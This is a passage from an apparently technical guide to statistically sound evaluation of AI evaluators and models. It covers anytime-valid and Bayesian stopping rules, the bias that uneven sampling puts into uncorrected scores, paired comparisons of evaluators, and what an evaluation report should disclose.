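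Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can still mislead, although the rule seems to favour neither high nor low scores. In an uneven sample, a narrow interval can simply mean that no heavily weighted failure has come up yet. Suppose the tester draws from our pool in proportion to difficulty and, from draw 50 onwards, stops once the interval is within 4 points on either side. About half of the tests contain no easy failure by draw 50. Their intervals are always narrow enough, so they stop immediately. Their estimated error rates average 10%, and about half of their intervals exclude the true rate of 14%. With the correct standard error, reaching that width would take about 290 draws.

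*Anytime-valid* intervals avoid this problem. The chance that the interval excludes the true value at any point in the test is at most 5%, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason. One way to build these intervals is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against each possible error rate. The bets are fair if that error rate is correct.

For an error rate of 14% and random draws, one possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.86 after each failure and by 0.86 after each pass. This bet is fair if 14% is correct, because the average multiplier is then 0.14 × 1.86 + 0.86 × 0.86 = 1. A gambler making fair bets has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The 95% interval therefore contains every error rate against which the gambler has never reached $20. After 8 failures in 20 draws, the gambler has about $23, so the interval permanently excludes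 14%.

*CELEUS* (2026) extends this idea to uneven draws without replacement. At each draw, it adds the known results of tested items, a surrogate's predictions for the others and a weighted correction from the new item. On average, this sum equals the pool's error rate regardless of the earlier draws, so the bets stay fair. The method also needs a limit on how much one result can change the gambler's money. In the experiments, each remaining item's probability was kept to at least 40% of its value under random sampling, which caps the weights at 2.5.

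The paper compared its method with Cer-Eval, an earlier method that divides the pool into groups and stops when the interval is narrow enough. Cer-Eval's guarantee assumes fixed groups, but the method keeps redrawing them based on the results so far. In simulated tests, its final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of 5%, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*. The researchers designed these simulations to expose the weakness, so 16.1% isn't a typical miss rate for Cer-Eval.

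*CELEUS* also reports needing 54% to 62% fewer labels than an anytime-valid method with random draws and no surrogate. This saving is less impressive next to a random test of fixed length. To reach an interval of ± 2.5 points, the new method used a median of 3,156 labels on film reviews, 3,242 on MMLU and 5,840 on news topics. An ordinary 95% interval is that narrow after at most 1,537 random items. Even Hoeffding's inequality, a conservative bound that doesn't rely on a bell curve, guarantees that width after 2,952. (The best surrogate and model pairing on MMLU did need only about 1,480 labels.)

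A tester who knows the required precision can therefore fix the test length and avoid the problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which also studies anytime-valid intervals, mentions an analytical argument that uniform sampling may be competitive. Anytime-valid methods are more useful when the budget might run out unexpectedly, or when the tester wants to stop as soon as a model has clearly passed or failed a threshold. If only a few checks are planned, a simpler method is to use a wider interval at each one. With four checks, using a 98.75% interval each time keeps the total chance of a miss to about 5%, and each interval is about 27% wider than a 95% one.

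LURE and similar estimators are unbiased at a fixed number of draws, but may be biased when the stopping point depends on the results. An anytime-valid interval doesn't remove any such bias from the score.

### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior distribution for the accuracy and updates it with each result. The updated distribution depends only on the prior and the results, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. This is called the *stopping rule principle*. A 95% *credible interval* contains the accuracy with 95% probability according to the tester's model, but intervals built this way may contain the accuracy in fewer than 95% of repeated tests.

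*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Bayesian stopping tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It stops collecting data when a 97% credible interval is less than 5 points wide, or when more data no longer narrow the interval much. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times its actual width, since a rare success may not have appeared yet.

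In nine tests of about 200 items with ten attempts each, the tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average. Much of the saving may come from skipping repeated attempts, because trying each item only once would save 90%. The second stopping condition also seems to matter. For a model with about 50% accuracy, an interval 5 points wide requires almost 1,900 independent answers, but the test of GPT-4o on GPQA, where accuracy was also about 50%, would have stopped after at most about 810, probably while the interval was still wider than 5 points.

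In a separate simulation, the tool's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited sample sizes and stresses that the tool controls the interval's width, not its coverage. The method assumes that items arrive in random order and are interchangeable within each group. Choosing items adaptively may break these assumptions, so a tester who draws hard items more often can't simply add this stopping rule.

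### When uncorrected scores reverse a ranking

Suppose a tester compares the evaluator with 86% pool accuracy to another that fails every item with probability 20%. For each evaluator, the tester draws items with probability proportional to their difficulty for that evaluator. The first scores 62.9% without correction. The second finds every item equally difficult, so the tester draws its items uniformly and it scores 80%. The uncorrected scores put the second evaluator 17 points ahead, although its pool accuracy is 6 points lower.

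More generally, the expected uncorrected error rate under this sampling rule is Σp²/Σp, which is high when failures are concentrated in a few predictably hard items. Better predictions therefore make an evaluator look worse. If the tester had no useful predictions for the first evaluator and drew items at random, that evaluator would score 86%.

One remedy is to compare the corrected estimates. With 100 draws each, the √p rule gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the first evaluator and 4.0 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 4.0²) = 4.9 points, too large to establish a 6-point lead. Each evaluator would need about 260 draws for the interval for the difference to exclude zero in a typical test.

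### Comparing evaluators on the same items

The tester can instead give both evaluators the same items and compare their results item by item. For each item, the difference is 1 if only the second evaluator fails, −1 if only the first fails, and 0 if they get the same result. The tester weights these differences, averages them and calculates the standard error from their spread.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise if the evaluators tend to fail the same items. Suppose one fails 14% of the pool, the other fails 20%, and both fail the same 10%. They then disagree on 14% of the pool, and with 100 random items the difference between their failure rates has a standard error of 3.7 points. With a separate random sample of 100 items for each evaluator, the standard error would be 5.3 points, so pairing roughly halves the number of items each evaluator needs to judge. Each item also needs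 to be labelled only once for both evaluators.

Pairing doesn't improve precision for the two evaluators in our ranking example. The second evaluator fails every item at the same rate, so its failures are unrelated to the first one's, and the standard error is 5.3 points with or without pairing.

A shared sample still needs weights. If the tester draws it in proportion to the first evaluator's difficulties, the uncorrected scores are again 62.9% and 80%. Weighting corrects the bias, but the standard error of the difference is 7.3 points, larger than with random draws, because the sample contains few easy items and the evaluators often disagree on those. Averaging the sampling probabilities that suit each evaluator lowers the standard error to 5.6 points. For this pair, even the best sampling rule would only lower it to 5.2, so random draws are the sensible choice.

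To check whether early stopping biased the scores, Pilditch paired each item's result in the full run with its result in the shortened run. Across the nine tests, the average difference was 0.03 percentage points, with a 97% interval from −0.2 to 0.3. The two runs share many answers, so their results should agree much more closely than results from two different models.

### What to report and what to check

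A reader can't reconstruct an uneven sample from the final score, so the tester should publish the information in the table, ideally with one row of data for each draw.

| What to report | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Does the score estimate pool accuracy, accuracy on future work, ability, or something else? |
| Pool | Where did the items come from, how many are there, and did anyone remove some because a model passed or failed them? |
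| Difficulty predictor | What data did it use, and do the predicted failures match those in a random pilot? |
| Each draw's probability | Did every item have a chance of selection, and is the average weight close to 1? |
| Corrected and uncorrected accuracy | Can the reviewer recalculate both from the published results? |
| Largest weight | How far could a single result move the estimate? |
| Random audit subset | Does its plain score agree with the corrected estimate? |
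| Heavily weighted failures | Are the answer keys and grades right? |
| Stopping rule | When did the tester choose it, how often did they check the results, and which condition ended the test? |

The average weight is a quick check on the recorded probabilities, because its expected value is 1. For 100 draws from this pool, its standard deviation is about 0.11, so the average of 1.16 in our run is within the range expected by chance. An average of 1.5 would suggest that the tester recorded the wrong probabilities or discarded some draws. The same check works for LURE's weights.

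The gap between corrected and uncorrected accuracy shows how strongly the sampling affected the score. In our run, uncorrected accuracy was 66% and corrected accuracy was 85.4%. *CELEUS* limited the probabilities, which kept the draws closer to random, and the uncorrected score in its experiments was off by only about 1 to 2 points. A small gap can also mean that the predictor didn't find the hard items.

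The two easy failures in our run account for 5.6 of its 14.56 weighted failures, or 38% of the estimated error rate. If one of them has a wrong answer key, the estimate falls from 14.6% to 11.8%. The reviewer should check these two results first, and then some heavily weighted passes.

For the audit subset, the tester draws perhaps 50 items at random from the whole pool and reports the results separately. If the true accuracy is 86%, the evaluator should pass about 43 of them, give or take 2 or 3. Passing only 36 would be a clear warning. The score on 50 items is too imprecise to reveal a bias of a few points, but even one failure that the predictor missed can be a warning, as in the search for rare failures. If 2% of the pool consists of confident errors, a random sample of 50 items has a 64% chance of including at least one.

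Reports should also distinguish what the tester planned from what they decided after seeing results. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) discloses in its reproducibility statement that the researchers fixed the plan for a coding benchmark before they looked at which answers were correct, but planned another study after inspecting the outcomes. It also lists the assumptions behind each interval. A tester who changed the sampling rule or extended the test after seeing a disappointing score should disclose this too, because an ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for such decisions.
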